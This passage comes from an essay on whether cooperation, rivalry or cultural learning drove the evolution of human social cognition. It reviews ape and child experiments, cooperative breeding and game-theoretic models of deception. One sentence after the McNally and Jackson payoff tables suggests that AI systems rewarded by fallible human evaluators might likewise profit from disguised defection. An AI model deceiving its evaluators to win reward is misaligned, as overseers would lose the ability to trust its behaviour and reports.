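Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) tried to settle the matter by interrupting joint activities. They gave four tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees, and similar tasks to children of 18 and 24 months. Some tasks had a practical goal, such as getting food out of an apparatus with a partner. Others were purely social, such as bouncing a ball on a small trampoline that two players had to lift together. At some point the adult partner suddenly stopped. Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, sometimes by pulling the adult's arm. The chimpanzees had coordinated well with the adult until then, but none of them ever tried to do this, even when the task offered food. After getting a toy out of the apparatus, children often put it back to start again.

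The same three chimpanzees took part in a test of whether they understood both roles in an activity. A person held out a plate and had the chimpanzee put a toy figure on it, then gave the chimpanzee the plate and held up the figure. Two of the three held out the plate, but they did not look at the person's face, so Tomasello and Carpenter did not count this as an offer. In a similar test, some 12-month-old infants held out a basket and looked at the adult. Researchers use the look to the face as a criterion in studies of infants, but an ape might make an offer without it.

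Chimpanzees hand over objects that others cannot reach, but three young chimpanzees that Moll and Tomasello describe did not help a person with other kinds of problems. Infants of 18 months helped more widely, for instance by opening a cabinet so that an adult could put books inside. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (2021) cites experiments in which chimpanzees rarely helped unless the one in need signalled, for example by stretching out an arm. Researchers disagree about why the signal matters. It might make the other's goal clear, draw attention to the task, or simply pester the helper into acting to make it stop. If chimpanzees need the signal to recognise the goal, some of their apparent indifference may be a failure to notice that help is needed.

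### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

Most of these experiments involved very few apes, and each tested a single skill. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave a much broader set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Each individual took 16 tests over several days. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, and six were about the social world.

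If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount in both areas. The researchers predicted instead that the children would be ahead only in the social tests. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
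| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tests** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The prediction held up well, but the overall social score exaggerates the difference. Just three social learning trials, in which an experimenter demonstrated how to solve a problem, make up a third of that score. Without those trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. All three species did about equally well in one of the communication tests, which required pointing to a cup to get a hidden reward. The physical scores were equal overall but differed on some tests. Chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%), and children were better at working out which cup held a reward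 from the noise it made when shaken.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's success in causal tests could mean that humans are especially good at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They also discuss the objection that humans designed and ran all the tests. They reply that earlier studies found no significant effect of using a human partner rather than an ape, and that the apes were bolder than the children during testing. Even so, the children were tested by a member of their own species and had been talking for about a year.

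The study is good evidence that the early human advantage is mainly social. It is weaker evidence that cooperation caused that advantage, because Herrmann and colleagues were testing whether humans have special skills for acquiring culture. Learning from others and working with them are different activities, and either could have been the main source of selection.

### Foraging, childcare and learning

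Tomasello's original explanation was collaborative foraging. Human ancestors came to depend on food that they could only get together, such as large game. They had to plan, communicate, adjust to each other during the hunt, help partners in difficulty and divide the catch so that everyone would be willing to hunt again. In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello places the first stage of this change about 400,000 years ago. Individuals chose their partners, and those with a reputation as bad partners risked starving, so individuals benefited from considering how they appeared to others. Researchers can also use formal models to study whether this kind of conditional cooperation favours thinking about other minds.

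This explanation does not easily account for shared intentionality in infants, who will not hunt or gather anything useful for years. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy and others have proposed that shared intentionality originated instead in cooperative breeding, in which group members other than the parents help care for and feed the young. A chimpanzee mother lets no one carry off her infant for at least its first six months. Human mothers, by contrast, accept a great deal of help, as do marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys whose whole group carries and feeds the infants.

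Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik (2009), in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, argue that raising young cooperatively makes animals more inclined to help. In experiments, marmosets gave food to other group members, related or not, without being begged or getting anything for themselves. Chimpanzees in comparable tests did not, and capuchin monkeys, which share some childcare, fell in between. However, one study of tamarins conflicted with the others, and chimpanzees may help more when food is not involved.

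Marmosets are helpful, but they have not developed anything like human thought. Burkart and colleagues explain this by saying that cooperative breeding supplied only the motive to help. Human ancestors already had an ape's understanding of what others see and want, which apes use mainly to compete. Once shared childcare had made these ancestors more helpful, they could use the same understanding to cooperate. If this is right, human social skill and the willingness to use it to help others had separate origins, and human social cognition needed both. The absence of marmosets and tamarins from the catalogue of deceptions is consistent with this account, but it is weak evidence because few researchers studied them.

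Tomasello and Iván González-Cabrera combined the two explanations in 2017. In their model, infants with many potential carers had to compete for attention, even with their siblings. Those who were better at sharing smiles, and later at sharing attention, received more care. These skills developed further as children grew up, and adults used them in foraging. The model thus gives rivalry a role in the origin of cooperation, although the infants competed by engaging their carers rather than by outwitting anyone.

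Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, accepts that both causes mattered but objects to their order. The model explains shared attention as an ape's understanding of others plus a new desire to share. One problem is that sharing attention requires each partner to be aware that the other is aware of them. There is little or no evidence that apes can think about what others think of their own thoughts, so the desire alone would not have been enough. The same objection applies to Burkart and colleagues, who also hold that apes lacked only the motive.

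Planer's other problem with the model is that an infant could win extra care by sharing attention only if adults already felt closer to someone who shared attention with them. Experiments suggest that people today do feel this way. But in the model infants were the first to share attention, so it is hard to see why adults would already have had this tendency. The tendency would make much more sense in a species that already relied on working together, because a partner attending to the same thing is easier to predict and work with.

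Planer therefore reverses the sequence. Adults first developed shared intentionality for foraging, probably first by learning and adjusting to new conditions and later through genetic changes. Cooperative breeding then favoured children who developed the same abilities earlier in life. This solves both problems and explains why children develop the skills so long before they need them for foraging. But there is no direct evidence of when human ancestors first shared attention, so the argument rests on which account is more coherent.

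Planer also grants that rivalry could in principle have produced the ability to think about what others think of oneself, but he finds it puzzling, if so, that chimpanzees did not evolve this ability. This is a reasonable argument against rivalry alone, but it doesn't exclude rivalry among ancestors whose lives differed from a chimpanzee's in other ways, for instance because they had language or lived among hostile groups.

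A third explanation, cultural learning, is based on knowledge rather than joint work or childcare. Once a group has accumulated useful techniques, individuals who are good at learning them have an advantage. As learners improve, the group can retain more knowledge, which makes learning even more valuable. This process reinforces itself, like the Machiavellian arms race, but it favours the best learners rather than the best schemers. Theory of mind would help a learner tell which of an expert's actions are deliberate and what they are for.

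### Strategists or learners

Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested this idea against the Machiavellian one in an experiment with 280 children in Vancouver, aged from about three to seven. A proposer divided four stickers between two baskets. A responder then chose one basket, and the proposer kept the stickers in the other. If the responder wants as many stickers as possible, the proposer does best by putting two in each basket.

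Each child first watched one of four demonstrations, in which two adults played three rounds. The child then took over as proposer for four rounds against the same responder. A child who copied the adult proposer would sometimes behave differently from one who used what the demonstration revealed about the responder.

| What the child saw | A copier should split | A strategist should split | Even splits in round 1 |
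|---|---|---|---|
| Baskets hidden from view | No prediction | No prediction | 62% |
| Even split | Evenly | As if the baskets had been hidden | 91% |
| Uneven split, responder took one sticker | Unevenly | Unevenly | 28% |
| Uneven split, responder took three stickers | Unevenly | Evenly | 28% |

The greedy responder provides the decisive test, because a child who copied the uneven split of three and one got one sticker instead of the two from an even split. Most children copied anyway, and their choices changed little over the four rounds. Older children were, if anything, more influenced by an uneven demonstration than younger ones. The researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 39 more children and checked that they understood the rules.

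The adult proposer also did several pointless things before each split, such as tapping every sticker twice. Children who scored higher on tests of theory of mind copied fewer of these actions, whereas those with higher general ability copied more. Theory of mind scores were not reliably related to whether children chose the most profitable split. This suggests that young children use their understanding of other minds more to decide what to copy than to beat an opponent.

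But the game may have favoured copying. The adults' rounds served as instructions, so a child could reasonably have thought an uneven split was part of the rules. The adult proposer also stayed in the room, which tends to make children imitate more. Baimel and colleagues reply that this pressure was the same in every condition, so it cannot explain why good mind-readers copied more selectively. They acknowledge that they tested only a narrow version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, the arms race in strategic reasoning, and not the broader version that includes alliances. All the children came from one city.

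Copying does not require cooperation either. Tomasello and Carpenter point out that an animal can learn by watching others who have no wish to teach it. The experiment therefore favours cultural learning over strategic reasoning in young children, but it provides no direct evidence for shared goals.

### How much mind-reading does communication need?

A different criticism concerns Tomasello's claim that people had to think about each other's thoughts to communicate cooperatively. In *A Natural History of Human Thinking*, he argues that an infant who finds a toy by following a pointing finger has inferred that the adult intends the infant to know where it is. Peters (2015), in *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, replies that there is no evidence that one-year-olds have a concept of knowledge. The infant might treat the adult as a sort of machine that points at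 whatever the infant is looking for, and would still find the toy.

Peters also cites experiments on adults by Savitsky and colleagues. In one, a listener followed a speaker's instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker could not see. When told to "move the mouse", the listener had to move a computer mouse that both could see and ignore a toy mouse that only the listener could see. Listeners made more mistakes with a friend than with a stranger. Peters argues that if perspective-taking had evolved for communication among close partners, people should do more of it with friends than with strangers. Friends can instead assume that they see things the same way and ask when something is unclear.

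The result for friends is weaker evidence against the cooperative account than it looks. People who can take another's perspective may not bother when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct. How people use the ability today is also poor evidence of why it evolved.

The machine explanation also doesn't easily account for an experiment by Grosse and colleagues, which Planer describes. An 18-month-old asked for a toy, such as a cow. The adult handed over the cow but said, "Oh, you want the horse?!" and apologised for not being able to give the child the horse. The children often repeated their request even though they were being given what they wanted. They didn't repeat it when the adult understood correctly but refused. A child who regarded the adult only as a means of getting a toy should have been satisfied with the cow. Planer doesn't conclude that toddlers consciously reason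 about other people's thoughts about them, but thinks some simpler process of that kind must be at work.

Peters's criticism is therefore strongest against the idea that early humans needed conscious reasoning of this sort. He suggests that the ability to think about what others are thinking about us evolved for social learning, in which a teacher may exaggerate or slow down a step and the learner has to understand why. This explanation replaces joint foraging with teaching, which is also cooperative.

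### Apes with a cooperative partner

The claim that apes do not share goals rests heavily on the three chimpanzees, aged between 33 and 51 months, that let their partner stop playing. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) tested 23 apes: 13 adult or nearly adult bonobos, five infant bonobos and five adult chimpanzees. An ape and a person played tug-of-war with a garden hose. The adult apes were much stronger than the person, so they had to hold back to keep the game going. Then the person dropped the hose and stood still.

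More than 60% of the adults responded on their first trial with what the researchers interpreted as an attempt to restart the game. They commonly used actions from the game itself. The infants never tried to communicate with the person on their first trial and rarely did so later. The earlier chimpanzees may therefore have failed because they were too young. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* (2025) describes the evidence on whether chimpanzees try to bring a partner back as mixed.

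Wanting a game to continue is different from feeling that the partner has broken a commitment. Researchers have tried to separate the two in children by comparing games played together with games played side by side. Children tried harder to bring the adult back if they had been playing together, and this effect was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds. Heesen and colleagues had no such comparison for the apes. The age difference also weakens the case for toddlers, since an 18-month-old who tugs at an adult's arm may just want to keep playing on the trampoline.

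In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes use theory of mind with a partner who is trying to help. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each watched someone hide food under one of three cups. A man sitting opposite would uncover the food for the bonobo if he knew where it was. In some trials he watched the hiding through a window in a barrier, and in others the barrier blocked his view. In both cases he then waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was.

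The bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when the man had not seen the food being hidden. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind, and the odds of pointing when the man knew where the food was were about 0.29 times the odds when he did not. In another test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so Nyota was not just reaching for the food. In a report by Michigan Public (2025), Catherine Crockford of the French research agency CNRS called the study a valuable contribution and noted that at least two of the three animals showed the effect.

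Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the man, but not that they understood his ignorance. They imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past the window near the key to the dungeon. The prisoner would bang on the window and point to the key without knowing what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo might hold back when it knows that its partner has seen the food, and point whenever it has no idea what he knows. A better test would be whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to search for information, or are surprised when he finds the food on the first try among 50 hiding places. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, agree that their experiment alone could not rule out this explanation.

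Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suspects that simple learning explains the bonobos' behaviour. Before the test, the bonobos had many trials in which the man saw the food being hidden and then gave it to them whether they pointed or not, so they could have learned that they didn't need to point in that situation. When the man's view was blocked, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning in their data, but this does not fully rule out learning before the test. Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested a much larger group of apes on a task the apes had not practised. Those apes changed how they pointed but, unlike human infants, did not give an ignorant partner more useful information. Townrow and Krupenye think apes may first need to learn that the partner will help once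 he knows where the food is.

Even if Townrow and Krupenye are right, their result contradicts only part of the Vygotskian case. It would mean that apes can use theory of mind with a helpful partner as well as against a rival. But the bonobos were pointing at food they wanted for themselves, and Moll and Tomasello already accepted that apes do this. Evidence that apes inform others when they themselves have nothing to gain would be a more serious challenge. Wild chimpanzees may come closest, since Crockford and colleagues found that they give more warning calls about a snake when nearby group-mates do not know about it. Townrow and Krupenye caution that the callers may have been reacting to their companions' behaviour or to their own alarm.

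## The case that cooperation and deceit drive each other

The Machiavellian and Vygotskian hypotheses differ over whether rivalry or cooperation did more to shape the human mind. On a third view, rivalry and cooperation drive each other. An animal that helps everyone will soon be supporting freeloaders, so natural selection favours conditional cooperation, which depends on judging partners well. Once most animals judge well, an open cheat gets little help, but a cheat that can pass for a good partner still gets plenty. Selection then favours better judgement, which in turn favours more skilful cheating.

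### When deception pays

The zoologists McNally and Jackson worked out part of this argument with a simple model. Individuals in a very large population play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, while defecting changes neither. Everyone follows one of three fixed strategies. Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators. Honest defectors never cooperate and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never cooperate either, but they give up d of their payoff to hide this, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about what they have done.

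Cooperators help honest defectors in a proportion s of interactions, because they make mistakes or have not yet learned what the partner is like. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q. A deceiver therefore gets their help in a proportion q + s − qs of interactions, because a cooperator either fails to recognise it or recognises it and cooperates anyway. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population, the average payoffs are as follows.

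| Strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz |
| Tactical deceiver | b(q + s − qs)x − d |
| Honest defector | bsx |

Suppose that almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, so that x is close to 1. The cooperators earn b − c from one another, and a lone deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d. Deceivers will spread if

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

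With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the payoffs in such a population are these.

| Strategy | Disguise works 80% of the time (q = 0.8) | Disguise works half the time (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tactical deceiver | 1.26 − d | 0.90 − d |
| Honest defector | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When a disguise works 80% of the time (q = 0.8), deceivers do better than cooperators as long as the cost of hiding, d, is below 0.26. At q = 0.5, deceivers do worse even if d is zero. With d at zero, they break even at about q = 0.58. Honest defectors do badly at both 0.8 and 0.5, which is why a disguise can be worthwhile despite its cost. If cooperators helped everyone (s = 1), an honest defector would get as much help as a deceiver and avoid the cost d. The same reasoning might apply to AI systems that earn their reward from fallible human evaluators.

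A fixed q cannot explain why deception lasts. If deceivers can invade, they replace the cooperators until nobody is left to exploit, and each deceiver then earns −d. Honest defectors earn 0, so they take over, and cooperation disappears along with deception. If deceivers cannot invade, they never become common.

Deception can last if it becomes less effective as it spreads. This is plausible because animals learn from experience, as the low-ranking chimpanzees did when they came to mistrust Puist. McNally and Jackson represent it with the simplest possible rule, q = 1 − y, under which a lone deceiver fools everyone and a deceiver surrounded by other deceivers fools nobody. A rare deceiver then earns b − d, which is more than the cooperators' b − c because the model assumes that hiding a defection costs less than cooperating. When deceivers are very common, a rare cooperator sees through them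 and loses only cs per round, or 0.1 in the example. It does better than the deceivers if d is larger than this. (The published paper has this last inequality the wrong way round.)

Each type then has an advantage when it is rare, and the two can settle into a stable mixture. With d = 0.2, for example, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both get a payoff of about 0.56 per round, compared with 1.00 in a population of only cooperators. An honest defector would get only about 0.20, so it could not invade. Deceivers become more common if deception takes less effort or if cooperation requires a larger sacrifice for the benefit it brings. But if they become too common, there is too little cooperation to make a disguise worthwhile, and honest defectors take over.

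The rule for q is an assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly real animals notice deception. The strategies are fixed, so no individual in the model becomes a better liar or a better judge. The model therefore gives a reason for deception to evolve, but the arms race in intelligence needs a further argument. McNally and Jackson also point out that a deceiver need not know that it is deceiving. They mention Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others, because deliberate lying is mentally demanding and liars may give themselves away by looking nervous. On that theory, selection for deception could favour individuals who know less about their own intentions.

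### Cooperation and deceit in 24 species

If deceivers can persist among conditional cooperators, species that cooperate in more ways should have more opportunities for deceit. McNally and Jackson tested this in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They took deception records from an enlarged version of Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and from later publications. Their analysis controlled for the evolutionary relationships between species, the number of papers on each species, and the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain).

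| Records included | Effect of cooperativeness | Effect of neocortex ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | β = 0.96, p = 0.010 | β = 0.83, p = 0.20 |
| Free-ranging and captive animals | β = 0.72, p = 0.005 | β = −0.04, p = 0.93 |

Here β is the change in the logarithm of one plus the deception frequency. A value of 0.96 means that one plus the frequency was about 2.6 times as high for each additional form of cooperation. The results were much the same when the two zoologists used absolute neocortex volume instead of the ratio.

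Byrne and Corp had linked deception to a large neocortex, and these results suggest that cooperation may explain at least part of that link. They do not rule out a role for the neocortex, because estimates from only 24 species are imprecise. The neocortex effect in free-ranging animals is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.63. The results also do not show that cooperation came first. Primates that live in close contact might cooperate and deceive more, and both behaviors might be easier to observe in them.

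McNally and Jackson warn that their deception data come almost entirely from anecdotes. Recording each form of cooperation as present or absent is also crude, since a species that shares food daily scores the same as one that shares it occasionally. They regard the analysis as initial support for their hypothesis and recommend watching animals during cooperative exchanges, where deception should be easier to find. They also predict more deception in forms of cooperation that require a greater sacrifice. Checking this prediction would be a better test of the hypothesis because it would compare particular interactions rather than whole species.

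Marmosets and tamarins seem to be a problem for the claim that cooperation and deceit drive each other, since they share food and childcare but are absent from the original catalogue. They may be absent because much of their help is unconditional, and an animal that gets food anyway has no need to deceive anyone for it. It may therefore be more informative to find out how much each form of cooperation depends on the partner's behaviour than to count the forms.

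### Evolving networks

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, had already looked at whether cooperation favours intelligence. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen, so intelligence must bring a considerable benefit to make up for this demand. They simulated populations of 50 small neural networks that played repeated games against one another. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten computing nodes, each with an optional memory node. A network with no such nodes made the same move every time.

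Networks with higher payoffs had more offspring, and mutations could add or remove nodes. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes, and larger networks incurred a fitness penalty. They ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each of two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The snowdrift game is named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck.

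| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |

Some networks evolved strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and others evolved something like "Pavlov", which repeats any move that scored well enough. Many took account of several earlier rounds. False cooperators also evolved. They cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, often making another cooperative move after many defections. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, whereas the 2013 model included deceivers from the start.

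Selection for intelligence was strongest in the prisoner's dilemma when cooperation was rising, and in the snowdrift game when cooperation was slightly above the level expected from a single round. Judgement is most valuable when cooperation is at an intermediate level. When everyone defects, there are no good partners to find, and a network that defects without any computation avoids the penalty for size. When nearly everyone cooperates, a network can do well by cooperating unconditionally. Defectors and false cooperators then exploit the unconditional cooperators that have spread, so cooperation falls again and the cycle restarts.

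Both uncooperative and cooperative strategies contributed to this selection in the prisoner's dilemma, but at different stages. When fewer than half of all moves were cooperative, selection for intelligence increased with the frequency of strategies that mostly defected. Above that level, it increased with the frequency of strategies similar to tit-for-tat (rank correlation 0.55). An arms race began among uncooperative but responsive players and continued among more cooperative ones, so it would be misleading to credit either rivalry or cooperation alone.

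More intelligence did not mean more cooperation on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less (a correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was positive but negligible (0.009), and it was statistically significant only because there were half a million generations of data. In both games, however, the more intelligent populations varied more in how much they cooperated, and they reached the highest levels of cooperation. A larger network could be better at finding and keeping good partners or better at exploiting them, and which ability was more advantageous depended on who else was in the population.

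Unlike primates, these networks received only payoffs as input and could not choose their partners, communicate, or watch others interact. The number of nodes measures how complex a network's behaviour can be, and McNally and colleagues do not claim that any network represented another's beliefs. The simulations show that conditional cooperation can select for more computation, but they give no reason to think it would take the form of theory of mind.

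### Why manipulation may not be central

Both models make detecting or evading defection a central problem of social life, but several researchers doubt that it is. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, discusses a model by the economist Robert Frank in which people choose partners who seem trustworthy. This rewards people for seeming trustworthy, and the best way to seem so may be to actually be trustworthy. In McNally and Jackson's terms, a convincing pretence might reduce fitness more than cooperating does, making d greater than c. A deceiver would then do worse than a cooperator even if its disguise always worked. McNally and Jackson exclude this case by assumption, so their conclusion depends on how hard it is to keep up a pretence. That probably varies, since a stranger can fake goodwill for an afternoon, but hunting partners who spend years together have many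 chances to notice the pretence.

In *Monkeys, markets and minds* (2006), Barrett and Henzi object to the idea that female monkeys groom one another mainly to secure allies. Female chacma baboons at De Hoop in South Africa groomed one another even though researchers saw only two coalitions between them in about 30,000 observer-hours. Females in the Drakensberg Mountains also groomed one another, though competition for food there was so weak that observers saw hostile encounters between them only about once in 500 hours.

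Barrett and Henzi suggest that grooming is valuable in itself, because it removes parasites from places an animal cannot reach and is pleasant to receive. They treat a baboon group as a market in which animals trade grooming for grooming or for other things, such as tolerance near food. An animal with several possible partners can choose whoever offers the best deal, so preventing defection is not the main problem. Baboons also groom each other in short bursts, taking turns. Neither partner gains much by leaving early, because the other still has grooming to offer.

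The market also explains why female baboons groom a mother before touching her infant, which one observer had called pretence. Barrett and Henzi found that females groomed mothers for longer when the group had fewer infants, as if scarcity made access more valuable. The effect was clear when the visitor outranked the mother, with a strong trend in the same direction when she did not. If the visitor is exchanging grooming for access, and the mother receives that grooming in full, the exchange involves no pretence.

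This market involves some coercion. At De Hoop, the lower-ranking partner in a grooming session gave more than she received, and the gap grew by about 28 seconds for each step in rank between them. It disappeared after a flood changed where the baboons fed and reduced competition for food. Dominant females had apparently been using the threat of force to get more grooming than they gave. Rivalry matters in Barrett and Henzi's account too, but it works through open power and requires little deception or mind-reading.

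Their evidence limits the deception argument without refuting it. A baboon can tell at once when its partner stops grooming, so a cheat will almost never go unnoticed, and q is close to zero. Deception should benefit a cheat mainly when help comes later or out of sight, such as support in a future fight or an honest share of food found elsewhere. Chacma females rarely fight for one another, but other primates do, and human cooperation includes many delayed and hidden contributions.

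Barrett has also questioned the models themselves. In a 2007 talk, *It's Very Dark Inside a Monkey's Head*, she argued that the prisoner's dilemma encourages researchers to see monkeys as versions of themselves, constantly tracking one another and plotting. *Experts in action* (Barrett, Henzi and Barton, 2022) adds that brains evolved primarily to control action, and that the emphasis on political cunning neglects the body. The warning against reading strategy into behaviour is fair, but a game-theoretic model describes which behaviour succeeds, and an animal can follow a successful strategy without understanding it.

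Sterelny's other objection concerns humans. In *Social Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Niche Construction* (2007), he agrees with defenders of the social intelligence hypothesis that external changes, such as a less predictable climate, cannot explain why humans are unique, because those changes affected many other species too. He also agrees that human ancestors must have responded largely to conditions that earlier ancestors had created. But he thinks the most important of these conditions was a new way of cooperating to get food, and that the physical environment continued to select for intelligence throughout.

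People faced danger together, using tools and information that others had given them. Whether someone survived an accident could depend on who was there to help and what they knew. On this account, understanding other people was useful largely because people relied on each other to deal with everything else. Sterelny does count misinformation among the things that a social world supplies, but deception is only one hazard among several, and being good at spotting liars would not have been enough to get food.

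### What each camp can accept

Machiavellian theorists can accept most of this. Byrne describes success in a primate group as a balance between cooperation and competition, and the model provides a mechanism for the arms race that he and Whiten had in mind. Even de Waal, who had inspired the hypothesis's name, came to have doubts about the label. According to The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, he felt uncomfortable applying it to a male chimpanzee waiting for the right moment to make peace with a rival. Machiavellian theorists would have to give up the narrow claim that outwitting rivals came first, because in the model a tactical deceiver can profit only where others already cooperate.

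Proponents of the Vygotskian hypothesis can accept that cooperation came first and created new opportunities for deceit. Tomasello's own account of foraging almost implies this, because a false reputation would have been very valuable to people whose survival depended on being chosen as partners. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperation selected for both shared intentionality and the abilities that deception requires.

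Neither the Machiavellian nor the cooperative account easily explains why two macaque species with different social styles performed similarly on tests of theory of mind. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 Barbary macaques, which are relatively tolerant, with 60 rhesus macaques, which are more despotic. If either harsher rivalry or greater tolerance were enough to improve theory of mind, one species should have done better. But the two species are closely related, and a difference in social style may need much longer to affect cognition, or may have no effect in animals that lack an ape's abilities to begin with.

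The third view does least to explain joint goals and shared attention, which matter most to Tomasello. Every player in both models pursues its own payoff. Two networks that play tit-for-tat can cooperate for thousands of rounds without a joint goal or any awareness of each other's attention, and deception requires neither. Conditional cooperation might explain why humans became such careful judges of one another, but not why a one-year-old points at something just to share an interest in it.

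## Which games reward modelling other minds

The simulated networks described above learned to cooperate and to cheat without a theory of mind. Other researchers have given simulated players a theory of mind to find out in which games it is worth having. They can change the game while keeping the players' minds the same, which nobody can do with baboons or children.

Theory of mind should help most in competitive games if it evolved for outwitting others, and it should help when players share a reward if it evolved for working together. Rineke Verbrugge of the University of Groningen has suggested a third possibility, that people needed the higher orders of theory of mind for mixed-motive situations such as negotiation. With Harmen de Weerd and Bart Verheij, she has tested all three ideas on similar simulated agents.

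### Contests

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) begins with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone, but cannot exploit an opponent's habits. The paper's agents look for such habits, for example a tendency to play paper.

| Order of theory of mind | How the agent reasons | What it plays |
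|---|---|---|
| Zero | She has mostly played paper, so she will play paper again. | Scissors |
| First | I have mostly played paper, so she expects paper and will play scissors. | Rock |
| Second | She has mostly played paper, so she thinks I will play scissors. She will therefore play rock. | Paper |

An agent can also reason at every order below its highest, and it has to discover which order best predicts the opponent. Its "beliefs" are just probabilities that the program stores. Take a first-order agent whose record of past rounds suggests that the opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Its first-order reasoning predicts paper, and its confidence in that reasoning is 0.9. It therefore gives the prediction 90% of the weight and the record 10%:

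P(paper) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93

The agent assigns a probability of 0.93 to paper, 0.05 to rock and 0.02 to scissors. Playing scissors then has an expected payoff of 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88, the highest of the three. If the opponent plays paper, the agent's confidence c rises to λ + (1 − λ)c, where λ is its learning speed, the weight it gives to the latest round. With λ = 0.6, confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96. After a wrong prediction, it would fall to (1 − λ)c, or 0.36.

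Each agent played an opponent one order below it, in 500 matches of 20 rounds for each combination of learning speeds. First-order agents beat zero-order opponents as long as their learning speed was above 0.1. Second-order agents beat first-order opponents by slightly less. Third-order agents had only a slim advantage over second-order ones, and when fourth-order agents played third-order ones, the faster learner tended to win.

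Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, which may leave too little room for deep reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues also tried a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other, but third-order agents still gained little. They then tried Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and plays one per round. The higher token wins the round, and players must plan ahead because each token can be used only once. The benefit again shrank sharply after the second order.

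The advantage of an extra order of reasoning shrinks when a third-order agent meets a second-order one, because the third-order agent has to predict an opponent that keeps changing its method. Both agents start by following simple patterns and move up an order whenever that predicts the other better. Once both are reasoning at the second order, none of the second-order agent's predictions work, so it loses confidence in all of them, goes back to following patterns, and then starts to move up again.

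Memory can also be a simpler alternative to theory of mind. In further experiments with rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its mind, but in Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not provide. A contest can therefore be too simple to reward modelling other minds, even when each player's aim is to predict the other.

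People may reason about as deeply as these results suggest is worthwhile. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, simulated a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 24 and gets a point for everyone who picked the number just below, with 24 counting as just below 1. Over 100 rounds, people changed their choices more like groups of second- or third-order agents than like groups of simpler ones, although people varied their choices more than any of the agents did.

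### Agreeing on a signal

Simple rules such as tit-for-tat can keep cooperation going, so the Groningen group looked at how it starts. *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses a common-payoff game, in which two players succeed or fail together. The players must invent a way to communicate. Each has a token in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and only the sender knows where the tokens should end up. The sender moves first and can communicate only through its moves, which must also bring its own token to the right square. Then the receiver moves.

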